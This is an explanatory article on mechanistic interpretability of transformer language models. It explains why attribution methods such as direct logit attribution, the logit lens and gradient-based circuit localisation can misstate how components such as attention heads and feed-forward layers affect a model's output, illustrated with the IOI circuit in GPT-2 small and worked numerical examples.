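# Explaining a large language model by its parts: why decomposition can misstate what the whole model does

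## Transformers, components and what an explanation by parts claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its behaviour. Most of this work concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots. Researchers usually begin by splitting the network into parts, called components, and giving each one a share of the credit for some output. A component is most often an attention head, a feed-forward layer or a neuron. What one component contributes depends on what the others are doing, so the shares can be calculated correctly and still give the wrong idea of what the network would do if a component changed.

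Researchers wanted to take neural networks apart before there were language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this aim from the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn concepts spread over many units. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of an image classifier and found edge detectors in its early layers. In 2020 the "Circuits" programme of Chris Olah and colleagues treated networks as features joined by algorithms that a person could follow. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, extended this approach to transformers, the architecture of modern language models. It compared the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. It covered only toy models of at most two layers and left out the feed-forward layers,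 which the team had found much harder to understand. The paper called this omission a major weakness.

### One token's way through a transformer

A language model splits a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. Here "Mary" should score high. In a decoder-only transformer, the design of GPT-2 and most language models since, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the model has to form its prediction at the last token, "to". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps from that token to a score.

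The model first looks up a vector for "to" in a table called the embedding matrix, and GPT-2 adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector kept at each token position. Every attention head and feed-forward layer adds its output to this vector, which has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

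Each layer then applies several attention heads side by side. A head moves information between positions. From the residual stream at "to" it computes a query vector, and from the stream at every position up to and including "to" it computes a key vector. The dot product of the query with each key, after division by a constant and a softmax (a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights summing to 1), gives the attention weights. The head then adds this vector at "to":

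$$a=\sum_{j}\alpha_j\,x_j\,W_V W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on that position, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices that project the vector into a smaller space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, and back. If a head puts nearly all its weight on "Mary", it adds a transformed copy of the stream at "Mary" to the stream at "to".

The feed-forward layer, or MLP, comes after the heads and processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a list of numbers, typically four times as long as the stream, and passes each number through a nonlinear function. The results are the activations of the layer's neurons. A second matrix maps these activations to a vector as wide as the stream, and the layer adds that vector to the stream.

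A normalisation step rescales the stream before each of these blocks takes its input. GPT-2 uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale and shift. Newer models often skip the subtraction. They also use other forms of attention and feed-forward layer, but these still add their outputs to the residual stream.

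After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Researchers often track the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. In the example, it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

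### The residual stream as a sum

Heads and feed-forward layers only ever add to the stream, so its final value at the last position is a sum:

$$x^{L}=x^{0}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H}a^{l,h}+m^{l}\right)$$

In this formula, $x^0$ is the embedding of "to", $L$ is the number of layers and $H$ is the number of heads in each layer. At this position, head $h$ of layer $l$ adds the vector $a^{l,h}$, and the feed-forward layer of layer $l$ adds $m^l$. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so (ignoring constant bias vectors) the sum has 1 + 144 + 12 = 157 terms. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it.

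The logit of a token $t$ is then

$$z_t=\mathrm{norm}(x^{L})\cdot u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to $t$. With $\sigma$ held at the value it took in this run, the normalisation is a linear map plus a constant, and the logit splits into one number per term. Scoring components by those numbers goes by the name direct logit attribution. But $\sigma$ comes from the whole of $x^L$, so a change to any one term rescales all the others.

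A more serious problem is that each term depends on the ones before it. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on the website of Columbia University's computer science department, discusses adding a vector $v$ to the stream partway through the network. Every later head and feed-forward layer then receives a different input and adds a different vector, so the final stream is not the old sum plus $v$. The note also points out that the last activation of any layered network is trivially a sum over its layers, with weight one on the latest and zero on the rest, so the additive form guarantees nothing by itself. Adding vectors to the stream does often change a model's behaviour in useful ways, but the note treats this as an experimental finding, not a consequence of the architecture. The sum of 157 terms is exact for one run but does not determine what the terms would be in another.

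### Adding up, predicting and describing

An attribution is a number that represents how much a component or an input token contributed to an output. Someone who publishes a set of attributions may be making any of three claims, which readers easily confuse.

The most modest claim is completeness: the numbers add up to the output. More exactly, they add up to the difference between this output and the output on some baseline, such as an all-black image for an image classifier. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) made completeness one of the selling points of its method, integrated gradients. For an input $x$, a baseline $x'$ and a model $f$, the contributions $\phi_j$ satisfy

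$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-f(x')$$

This is one equation with many unknowns, so dividing the total equally satisfies it, and so does giving everything to one part. Choosing among the possible divisions requires something beyond the equation. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method that splits a prediction among input features relies on assumptions, for instance about the baseline or about what it means for a feature to be absent. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

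A stronger claim is that the numbers predict what happens when somebody changes a part. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) puts this as a formal condition and calls it agreement. Let $\Delta\ell$ be the change in a logit that researchers observe after an intervention, and $\hat\Delta\ell$ the change they worked out beforehand from the attribution alone. Agreement requires

$$|\Delta\ell-\hat\Delta\ell|\le\xi$$

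for some small tolerance $\xi$. An explanation that correctly predicts how the whole model behaves, including when parts of it change, is a faithful explanation. Many attribution methods do not aim at this. Sarpong and Commey point out that most of them compute associations relative to a reference distribution, and that the results have a causal meaning only under assumptions that authors rarely state.

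The most ambitious claim is that the attribution describes the computation itself. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses "explanatory faithfulness" to mean that an explanation's steps match the model's internal mechanism, and contrasts it with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only matching outputs. Anyone who claims explanatory faithfulness also has to defend their choice of parts. Layers are a natural way to divide a network, but *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) notes that nothing guarantees that such boundaries coincide with units of computation a person could understand. Engineers chose the attention head as a unit, but training may have spread one operation over several heads or combined several operations in one.

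### Two switches

A lamp with two switches shows why completeness implies neither prediction nor description. Both switches are on and the lamp is lit, which counts as an output of 1. Removing a switch means turning it off. An OR lamp stays lit as long as either switch is on, while an AND lamp needs both.

| Effect on the output | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Cost of removing B alone | 0 | 1 |
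| Sum of the separate costs | 0 | 2 |
| Cost of removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 1 | −1 |

Interaction here means the effect of removing two parts together minus the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. In the OR lamp, removing either switch alone changes nothing, but removing both puts out the light. In the AND lamp, removing either switch puts out the light, so the separate effects add up to twice the light the lamp gives. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the same two gates to warn experimenters that breaking parts one at a time reveals both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate.

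If the baseline is both switches off, a complete attribution of the light to the switches must sum to 1, and because the switches are interchangeable, it is natural to give each ½. Both lamps therefore get the same attribution, but turning off one switch reduces the light by 0 in the OR lamp and by 1 in the AND lamp, not by ½ in either. A reader who had only the attribution could not tell which lamp it came from.

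Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a far more general result. Their theorem covers attributions that are complete and also linear, meaning that when a model is just a sum of separate functions of its features, each feature gets the credit it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, meet both conditions. For any reasonably rich class of models, including neural networks, such an attribution can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether the output rises when a given feature rises. This is because, as in the lamp example, many pairs of models share an attribution but respond quite differently to changes. An attribution of zero therefore does not mean that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a clinical-trials study that inferred from values near zero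 that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

The theorem is a worst-case statement about input features, and it does not apply where the model is known to be simple, for instance linear. Someone who wants to know how a model responds to a change can still make the change and observe the result, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

Testing a system shows how it responds to the changes somebody has tried, but may not show how it computes the response. An OR lamp, which lights when at least one of two switches is on, might contain a circuit that checks for this directly, or one that checks whether both switches are off and inverts the answer. The two designs respond identically to every setting of the switches, so only examining the parts in between could tell them apart. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the same caution to language models in *Causality is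 Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If researchers disable a set of components and a behaviour disappears, they have learned the effect of that intervention on the prompts they tested. They have not yet shown that the behaviour could be located only in those components, or that the result holds for other prompts.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The sentence about Mary and John is the standard test case for these questions. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named the task indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on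 average.

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and answering with the one left. Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-2 small does something similar with 26 of its 144 attention heads. They called this set a circuit, meaning a subgraph of components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour, and sorted the heads into seven groups. One group is called S-Inhibition, where "S" stands for the subject, here "John".

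| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", they store the information that "John" came just before. |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", they attend to the first one and pass on its position. |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", they use the Previous Token heads' output to find the word after the first "John", and so signal the repetition by another route. |
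| S-Inhibition | 4 | At "to", they pick up the repetition signal from the second "John" and turn the Name Movers' attention away from that name. |
| Name Mover | 3 | At "to", they attend mostly to "Mary" and raise the score of the name they attend to. |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | At "to", they attend to names in the same way but lower the score of the name they attend to. |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | They do little of the copying in a normal run and take it over when researchers disable the Name Movers. |

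The evidence for these roles is uneven. To test the Name Movers, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also listed checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction heads that they had not had time to run, and they describe their suggestion that the Negative Name Movers hedge against confident mistakes as speculation. All of this evidence comes from one small model and one narrow family of sentences. Even so, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls IOI the most common benchmark for methods that locate a behaviour in a model, and the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic model.

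The circuit contains no feed-forward layers, because Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention. They did test these layers by ablation, which removes a component's output or replaces it with zero, an average, or its value on another input. The model still performed the task well when any single feed-forward layer except the first was ablated, but it could not do the task when all the feed-forward layers after the first were ablated together. The OR lamp shows the same pattern.

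The heads show the same pattern. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures the model's margin for the right name over the wrong one, which is 2.57 in the intact model. Ablating each of the three Name Movers and eight backups separately gives reductions that add up to 0.67. Ablating all eleven together lowers the margin by 1.30, so the interaction, 0.63, is nearly half of the joint effect. For a random set of eleven heads, the separate effects came close to adding up to the joint effect, so the gap is not just a result of ablating many heads at once.

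The AND pattern appears earlier in the chain, where the S-Inhibition heads need the repetition signal that the Previous Token, Duplicate Token and Induction heads supply. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all 36 pairings of the four S-Inhibition heads with these nine heads and found a negative interaction in every one, from −0.004 to −0.503 in logit difference. Scoring heads one at a time therefore understates the combined effect of the Name Movers and their backups, and counts part of the repetition signal twice.

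## Adding up what each component writes to the output

Direct logit attribution, the simplest way to divide an output among components, gives each vector in the residual stream's sum a share of a logit. It takes little compute and often identifies components that matter. But removing a component might affect the model quite differently than the component's share suggests.

### Direct logit attribution

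Suppose a researcher wants to know how much one head favoured "Mary" over "John" in the earlier example. The researcher runs the model once and saves the vector $c$ that the head added to the stream at "to", together with the final normalisation's standard deviation $\sigma$. The next step is to normalise $c$ by itself, using the saved $\sigma$, and to take the dot product with the difference between the two names' unembedding columns:

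$$\mathrm{DLA}(c)=\frac{\gamma\odot(c-\bar c)}{\sigma}\cdot(u_{\text{Mary}}-u_{\text{John}})$$

Here $\bar c$ is the mean of the entries of $c$, and $\gamma$ is the normalisation's learned scale, which multiplies the vector entry by entry. A score of 1 means the head's vector accounts for one unit of the logit difference. The scores of all 157 terms in GPT-2 small, plus a constant for the learned shift and biases, add up to the model's logit difference. The method needs only one run of the model and no training.

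*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) applied this method to a task with made-up labels. Each prompt contains a dozen sentences labelled "foo" or "bar" according to some property, such as sentiment, and the model has to label one more. The 36-layer Qwen3-4B scored the right label above the wrong one by 0.68 on average, and the components' contributions added up to the model's score difference with an average error of 0.045. Attention heads in the last six layers contributed 0.66 to the difference and heads in the nine layers before them 0.14, while the last feed-forward layers contributed −0.11. The sum is an identity that would hold however the model worked, so Gao and Gao used it to check that they had calculated the contributions correctly, and tested their explanation separately by intervening on the model.

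### The logit lens

A closely related method, the "logit lens", projects the whole stream partway through the network instead of a single component's vector. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The method takes the stream after some middle layer, normalises it, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix as if it were the final layer's output, and shows which tokens score highest. If $\sigma$ stays fixed, the change in a token's score from one layer to the next is the direct logit attribution of everything the later layer wrote.

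In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. The guesses then moved gradually towards the final prediction, and often came close to it well before the last layer. After "model with 175", for instance, a middle layer's top guess was "million". One exception was a prompt that repeated a phrase containing "plasma". The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens did not show it until the very last layers. The information must have been in the network earlier, in a form that the unembedding matrix did not pick out.

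The post also explains why the lens need not work. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and undo the rotations at the end. It would compute the same outputs as GPT-2, but its middle layers would look like noise through the lens. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why transformers tend to keep the same coordinates, though neither guarantees it: each layer only adds to the stream, and a common training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows an example where the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The tuned lens and the more recent Jacobian lens replace the direct projection with a map that allows for the layers in between.

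### Additive but not linear

Both methods are open to the objection that John Hewitt raises in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*: the final stream is a sum, but not a linear function of any early part of it. A model with one early head and one later layer is enough to see the difference. The stream starts at $x_0$, the head adds $a$, and the later layer reads the result and adds $f(x_0+a)$. The final stream is

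$$x_0+a+f(x_0+a)$$

Without the head it would be $x_0+f(x_0)$. The head's full effect on the stream is therefore

$$a+\big[f(x_0+a)-f(x_0)\big]$$

Direct logit attribution scores only the head's direct contribution, $a$. It assigns all of $f(x_0+a)$ to the later layer, including the head's indirect effect, $f(x_0+a)-f(x_0)$. If $f$ were linear, this indirect effect would equal $f(a)$ (ignoring constants), and a researcher could calculate it from $a$ alone. Real layers contain nonlinear functions and normalisation, so it also depends on $x_0$ and on everything else the layer reads. In a deep network, each later head and feed-forward layer adds its own indirect effect. The attention weights of later heads can shift too, although some attribution methods hold them fixed.

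A common reply is that each layer at least begins with a linear operation, multiplication by a weight matrix. Hewitt answers that a linear first step does not make the whole function any more linear. He applies the same argument to the logit lens, since treating its output as the word the model is about to produce assumes that the computation from the middle layers to the last is linear. He accepts that such methods often give sensible results, and thinks this could be because residual connections probably make it easier for training to find functions that behave roughly additively.

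The omitted brackets can be large. The heads that Gao and Gao studied include about ninety "readers", which look up examples similar to the new sentence and copy their labels to the last position. When Gao and Gao changed the prompt to favour the other label, the readers' layers directly contributed about a quarter of the swing in the output. On a related set of prompts, transplanting the outputs of twenty readers from the altered run into the original one reproduced 60% of the swing. About a third of that effect went straight to the logits, and the rest went through later heads and feed-forward layers. Direct logit attribution therefore gives most of the credit to the last components to write the answer, even when they are passing on information from earlier ones.

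### Normalisation

The final normalisation distorts the scores even when no later component responds. Suppose that component A writes $(3,0)$ and component B writes $(0,4)$, and that the model divides their sum by its length and outputs the first coordinate. The sum is $(3,4)$, its length is 5, and the output is 3/5 = 0.6. With the length held at 5, A's score is 0.6 and B's is 0. But without B, the model would divide $(3,0)$ by its length of 3 and output 1, so B lowers the output by 0.4 despite its score of 0.

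The opposite error is to credit a component that has no effect on the output. Add a third component, C, which writes $(3,4)$, doubling the stream to $(6,8)$. The length is now 10 and the output is still 0.6, of which A and C each get 0.3. Yet removing C leaves the output unchanged, because C only lengthened the stream. *READ* (2026), a paper on attributing the decisions of a video model, makes this objection to the usual projection. In that model, between 32% and 44% of the direction used for scoring pointed along the stream, where a small change alters the stream's length but not the output. The paper instead tracks the normalised output as each layer writes and credits the layer with the change. If A writes first in the two-component example, the output goes to 1 and B then brings it down to 0.6, so A gets 1 and B gets −0.4. These shares still add up, and they capture B's effect. But if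 B writes first, it gets 0 and A gets 0.6. The layers of a network have a fixed order, but the heads within a layer write at the same time, so dividing a layer's credit among them would require a further assumption.

Language models show the same problem. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured it for every attention head in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 text sequences of 512 tokens. They compared each head's direct logit attribution with its direct effect, which they found by subtracting the head's vector from the final stream and normalising again:

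$$\mathrm{DE}(c)=\mathrm{norm}(x^L)\cdot u_t-\mathrm{norm}(x^L-c)\cdot u_t$$

The average gap between the two numbers was 49% of the average size of the direct effect. Baroni and colleagues then replaced $\sigma$ with a constant in one normalisation step after another, training the model a little further after each replacement so that it could adapt. The gap in the resulting model was zero. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the versions without normalisation predicted text only slightly worse than the best version with it. Researchers can therefore remove this error by studying a slightly different model. Even then, the scores are exact only for direct effects, and the brackets in Hewitt's argument remain.

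The 49% may overstate the error for a logit difference, because Baroni and colleagues scored one token's logit at a time. Removing a component usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and can shift every logit together. A shared shift cancels out of the difference between two logits, which is one good reason to work with differences. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) removed components from GPT-2 and compared the change in a token's raw logit with the change in its lead over the strongest competitor. The two measures disagreed in a median of 39% of cases about whether the removal had helped or harmed the token.

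### Erasure

Direct logit attribution assumes that a vector stays in the residual stream once a component has written it. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that this might be false, because a network has many more neurons and head outputs than the stream has dimensions. Some components might make room by reading what an earlier component wrote and adding its negative to erase it.

When a later component erases most of what an earlier one wrote, the scores of both can mislead. Suppose an early head adds 2 to a logit difference, and a later head reads this contribution and writes −1.8. The two scores correctly sum to the heads' combined effect of 0.2. But without the early head, the later head would have nothing to erase and would write nothing, so removing the early head would lower the logit difference by only 0.2, a tenth of that head's score.

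Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case like this in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers and a stream of 512 dimensions. To track how much of one vector $b$ is present in another vector $a$, they used the projection ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

A ratio of 1 means that $b$ is fully present in $a$, 0 means that $a$ has no component along $b$, and a negative value means that $a$ points partly the other way. Janiak and colleagues measured this ratio on 300 samples of the training data, with $b$ as the output of a head and $a$ as the stream at later points. For L0H2, a head in the first layer, the ratio was about 1 until the third layer and then fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2 and together removed about 90% of its output in the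 median case.

To test whether the opposite directions were a coincidence, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the information that the six heads copy, and left everything else unchanged. The heads then stopped erasing, and the ratio after the third layer's attention stayed at 0.91. So the heads were responding to what L0H2 had written.

Janiak and colleagues then used direct logit attribution to score L0H2 and the erasing heads on the model's top two predictions at each position across 30 samples. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. The researchers also wrote four prompts designed to make the method give misleading scores. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", for which the model's top prediction is "bottom". Direct logit attribution gave L0H2 significant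 credit for preferring "bottom" to "top", but L0H2's score hardly changed when its input was replaced with unrelated text. The head pushes towards "bottom" whatever its input, and other heads later remove most of the push. The same swap strongly affected the scores of four other heads that had ranked high on these prompts.

This example involves one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues built the prompts around tokens that the head's output favours. They do not say how common erasure is. They recommend averaging scores over prompts with different right answers, which should cancel a constant push like L0H2's. They also recommend checking the scores by intervening on the model.

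### Cancellation and the number of components that matter

Erasure is one way for positive and negative contributions to cancel. Cancellation is very common, which makes it hard to say how many components a prediction depends on. Researchers typically rank the components by contribution and count how many are needed to reach 90% of the total, but that count depends heavily on what the total includes.

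Suppose three components of a model contribute 0.3 each to the output, 1,000 contribute 0.01 each, and 990 contribute −0.01 each. The contributions sum to 1, and the top three components supply 90% of that. If we count only the positive contributions, the total is 10.9, and reaching 90% of it takes 894 components. If we add up the absolute values of all the contributions, the total is 20.8, and reaching 90% takes 1,785.

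Oskin measured this in real networks, using single neurons and single channels of attention heads as components instead of whole heads and layers. A channel is one of the numbers in a head's output before the model maps that output back to the width of the stream. Across six models he trained and twelve from other developers, the contributions opposing the predicted token were a median of seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. In his main model, which has the architecture of GPT-2 small and 46,080 components, they were twenty times as large. For a typical confident prediction in that model, the count was 53 components using the net, 11,974 using only positive contributions, and 23,971 using absolute values.

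Oskin regards the net as the right total, but the arithmetic alone does not show that only a few components matter to the prediction. If opposing contributions are twenty times the net, supporting ones must be about twenty-one times the net, so the 53 components supply only around 4% of the supporting total. Adding the next components in the ranking would take the running total far past the net before the negative contributions brought it back down. Ignoring the contributions that cancel requires evidence that they have little to do with the prediction.

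In his main model, about three quarters of the cancelling mass is a constant that each component writes at every position. He collected pairs of passages that end in the same four tokens but lead the model to confidently predict different next tokens, to test whether it specifically pushes down the losing token. It did not seem to. Opposing contributions were 0.96 times the supporting ones for the losing token, compared with 0.97 for another plausible token and 1.02 for a random one. In most cases the losing token still had net support, but less than the winner.

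Other studies have found opposition with a specific target. The Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small lower the score of the name they attend to. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao identified 24 heads that write against whichever label appeared most recently in the prompt. Disabling all of them raised the score difference by 1.39, nearly tripling it, while disabling 24 random heads raised it by 0.22. None of the 24 had an effect above about 0.13 on its own. These findings are compatible with Oskin's, since Oskin looked at ordinary text and much smaller components, and a narrow task can bring out a mechanism that matters little on average. But they are a reason to check negative contributions before dismissing them as background.

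### Testing the small sets

To test whether the highest-ranked components were necessary for a prediction, Oskin removed them at the position of the prediction, adding one more each time, until the top token changed. This worked for 73% of predictions, and the median number of components removed in those cases was 13. Removing the same number of random components rarely had any effect, so the ranking does find components that matter. A component's share of the support for a token also had a correlation of 0.60 with the damage from deleting that component.

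The scores predicted the sizes of the effects less accurately. If the contributions were independent, removing a set of components would lower the token's logit by the sum of their scores. The actual drop was 42% to 50% of that sum, because the remaining components changed what they computed and partly compensated for the removed ones, an effect called self-repair. On 28% of the predictions he checked in detail, removing a larger set restored an answer that removing a smaller set had changed.

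To test sufficiency, he kept a set of components, zeroed all other neurons and attention channels at that position, and checked whether the model still produced the same token. A search started from the components found in the necessity test, added others that supplied their inputs, and then dropped any that weren't needed. The median set had eight components. Random sets of that size never reproduced the token in 115 predictions. The eight components with the highest direct scores reproduced it only 7% of the time, so even a good ranking of contributions is a poor guide to which components can produce the answer together.

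| Model | Components for 90% of the net | For 90% of absolute values | Fewest top-ranked removals that change the answer | Smallest sufficient set found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's main model | 53 | 23,971 | 13 | 8 |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 81 | 21,390 | 12 | 6 |
| OPT (125 million) | 31 | 3,291 | 6 | 16 |
| Llama-3.2 (3 billion) | 162 | 122,212 | 14 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 191 | 210,394 | 9 | 2 |
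| Mistral (7 billion) | 330 | 194,783 | 34 | 2 |

These are medians over fairly confident predictions. The median of two for Qwen2.5 in the last column does not mean that two components can produce an answer by themselves, because the rest of the sequence runs normally and an attention channel in the set can collect information that the whole network computed at earlier positions. The search is also given the target answer and checks each step against it. For Qwen2.5 it succeeded on 32 of 60 predictions, and the median covers only those 32. The sets are not unique either. Oskin ran the search from two different starting points in the main model, and about a fifth of the resulting pairs of sets had no component in common.

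The choice of unit changes the counts too. When Oskin counted whole attention heads instead of channels, the number of components fell from 53 to 24. Direct scores also favour late layers, whose outputs go more directly to the logits. In the main model, the later half of the network got about twice as much credit as the earlier half, but removing the later half's top 16 components changed 32% of predictions, and removing the earlier half's top 16 changed 29%. A low count doesn't mean that the model or the explanation is good. The network from his worst failed training run predicted text far less well than the others, and a single component accounted for 90% of a typical prediction.

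## Tracing credit through attention and feed-forward layers

Direct logit attribution credits a component for what it writes to the residual stream, but it doesn't credit the earlier components and input tokens that supplied the information. Crediting those too requires tracing each contribution backwards through attention heads and feed-forward layers. Both kinds of layer multiply numbers that depend on the same stream, so credit no longer divides among the inputs as it would in a sum.

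### Credit for a product

An attention head multiplies the value at each position by an attention weight and adds up the results. Suppose one position has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4, so it contributes 2 to the output. Setting either number to zero removes the whole 2, so the separate effects add up to 4, as with the two switches of the AND lamp. A method could treat the weight as a constant and give all 2 units to the value, or give 1 to each. Both divisions add up to 2, but only the equal one gives any credit to the components that made the head attend to this position.

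The attention weight is itself computed from the product of a query and a key, and one component can influence both. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, show how this causes errors in methods that use gradients. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input changes slightly. In their example, an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero would lower the product by 180. Multiplying the gradient by the size of the change predicts a drop of 360, because the gradient adds the effect of changing the query with the key fixed to the effect of changing the key with the query fixed.

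### Competition between positions

The softmax adds an interaction of its own. Attention weights have to sum to 1, so when one position loses weight, others gain it.

Take a head that reads three positions with attention scores of 5, 5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The output is about 0.997, and each of the first two positions supplies half of it. Masking a position means preventing the head from attending to it:

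| Masked positions | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.498, 0.498, 0.003 | 0.997 |
| First | 0, 0.993, 0.007 | 0.993 |
| Second | 0.993, 0, 0.007 | 0.993 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

Masking the first position lowers the output by only 0.003, because nearly all of its attention weight moves to the second position, which has the same value. Masking both lowers the output by 0.997. This is almost exactly how the OR lamp behaves, and attributing half of the output to each position predicts neither result.

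Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair, and they prove that it makes gradients small too. Let $s_j$ be the attention score of position $j$, $\alpha_j$ its attention weight, and $g_j$ the change in the model's output $z$ per unit of that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j}=\alpha_j\sum_{k\neq j}\alpha_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

If the positions with large weights all have the same effect, then $g_j-g_k$ is zero wherever $\alpha_k$ is large, and the gradient with respect to the score is close to zero. In the example, the output changes by 1 per unit of the first position's weight, but by only 0.0017 per unit of its score. A method that assigns credit to the query and the key through this gradient will give them almost none.

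To see how often this happens, Edin and colleagues examined the most influential 1% of attention weights in several language models. They counted a case whenever at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal effects per unit of weight. Every input contained such cases, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Ablating the two largest scores together in these cases consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each one separately.

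Their method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), changes three steps of the usual gradient calculation. At each softmax, it recomputes the attention weights at a higher temperature by dividing the scores by a constant (2 in their experiments). In the example, the weights become 0.480, 0.480 and 0.039, and the formula gives the first score a gradient of 0.019, about eleven times the original. GIM also halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities, which corrects the 360 above to 180. Finally, it holds the normalisation's $\sigma$ fixed.

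Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a public benchmark for finding circuits in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. On a measure that is higher for circuits that better preserve the model's performance, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the next best gradient method, which uses integrated gradients, and 0.93 for a plain gradient estimate. GIM and the integrated-gradients method did about equally well on another measure, based on the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's. On IOI in GPT-2 small, intervening on every connection separately scored slightly higher than GIM, 2.30 against 2.24, but required much more compute.

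The softmax correction may account for little of this gain. Edin and colleagues removed each of the three changes one at a time and used a test that needs less compute. It masks the input tokens with the highest attributions and measures how far the prediction falls. Over the thirty combinations of model and dataset they report, the average score is 0.67 for the full method, 0.66 without the softmax correction, 0.55 without the fixed $\sigma$ and 0.36 without the halving. The correction helped somewhat more when they kept only those tokens and masked the rest. They did not repeat this comparison for circuits, where redundant attention might matter more.

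The joint effect is also not always the right target. Someone who plans to block a single position in the three-position example needs the figure 0.003, and an estimate of the joint effect would mislead them. GIM assumes that any change disturbs all the interacting scores at once, and Edin and colleagues call this assumption naive.

### Following attention weights back to the input

The earliest accounts of a whole model's attention left out values. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular, as after "the key to the cabinets", or plural. They replaced each token in turn with a placeholder, measured the effect on the probability of the right answer, and compared these effects with the attention weights on 2,000 sentences. The average rank correlation between the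 two was 0.69 in the first layer, between −0.11 and 0.10 in the next three, and 0.29 in the last. In later layers, the vector at the position of "key" contains information from many tokens, so a head that attends to this position is attending to more than the word "key".

Their solution, attention rollout, multiplies the weights across layers. If the last position takes 40% of its content from some middle position, which took 30% of its own from "key", that route gives "key" 12%, and rollout adds up all such routes. To allow for what each position keeps from the layer below, it replaces each layer's attention matrix $W_{att}$, averaged over heads, with

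$$A=\tfrac12 W_{att}+\tfrac12 I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. At the last layer, the correlation with the placeholder test rose from 0.29 to 0.71. In a pretrained model for classifying sentiment, where Abnar and Zuidema compared the weights with gradients instead, it rose only from 0.09 to 0.13. They also warn that in decoder-only models, where early tokens are visible to more positions, rollout leans towards the start of the text.

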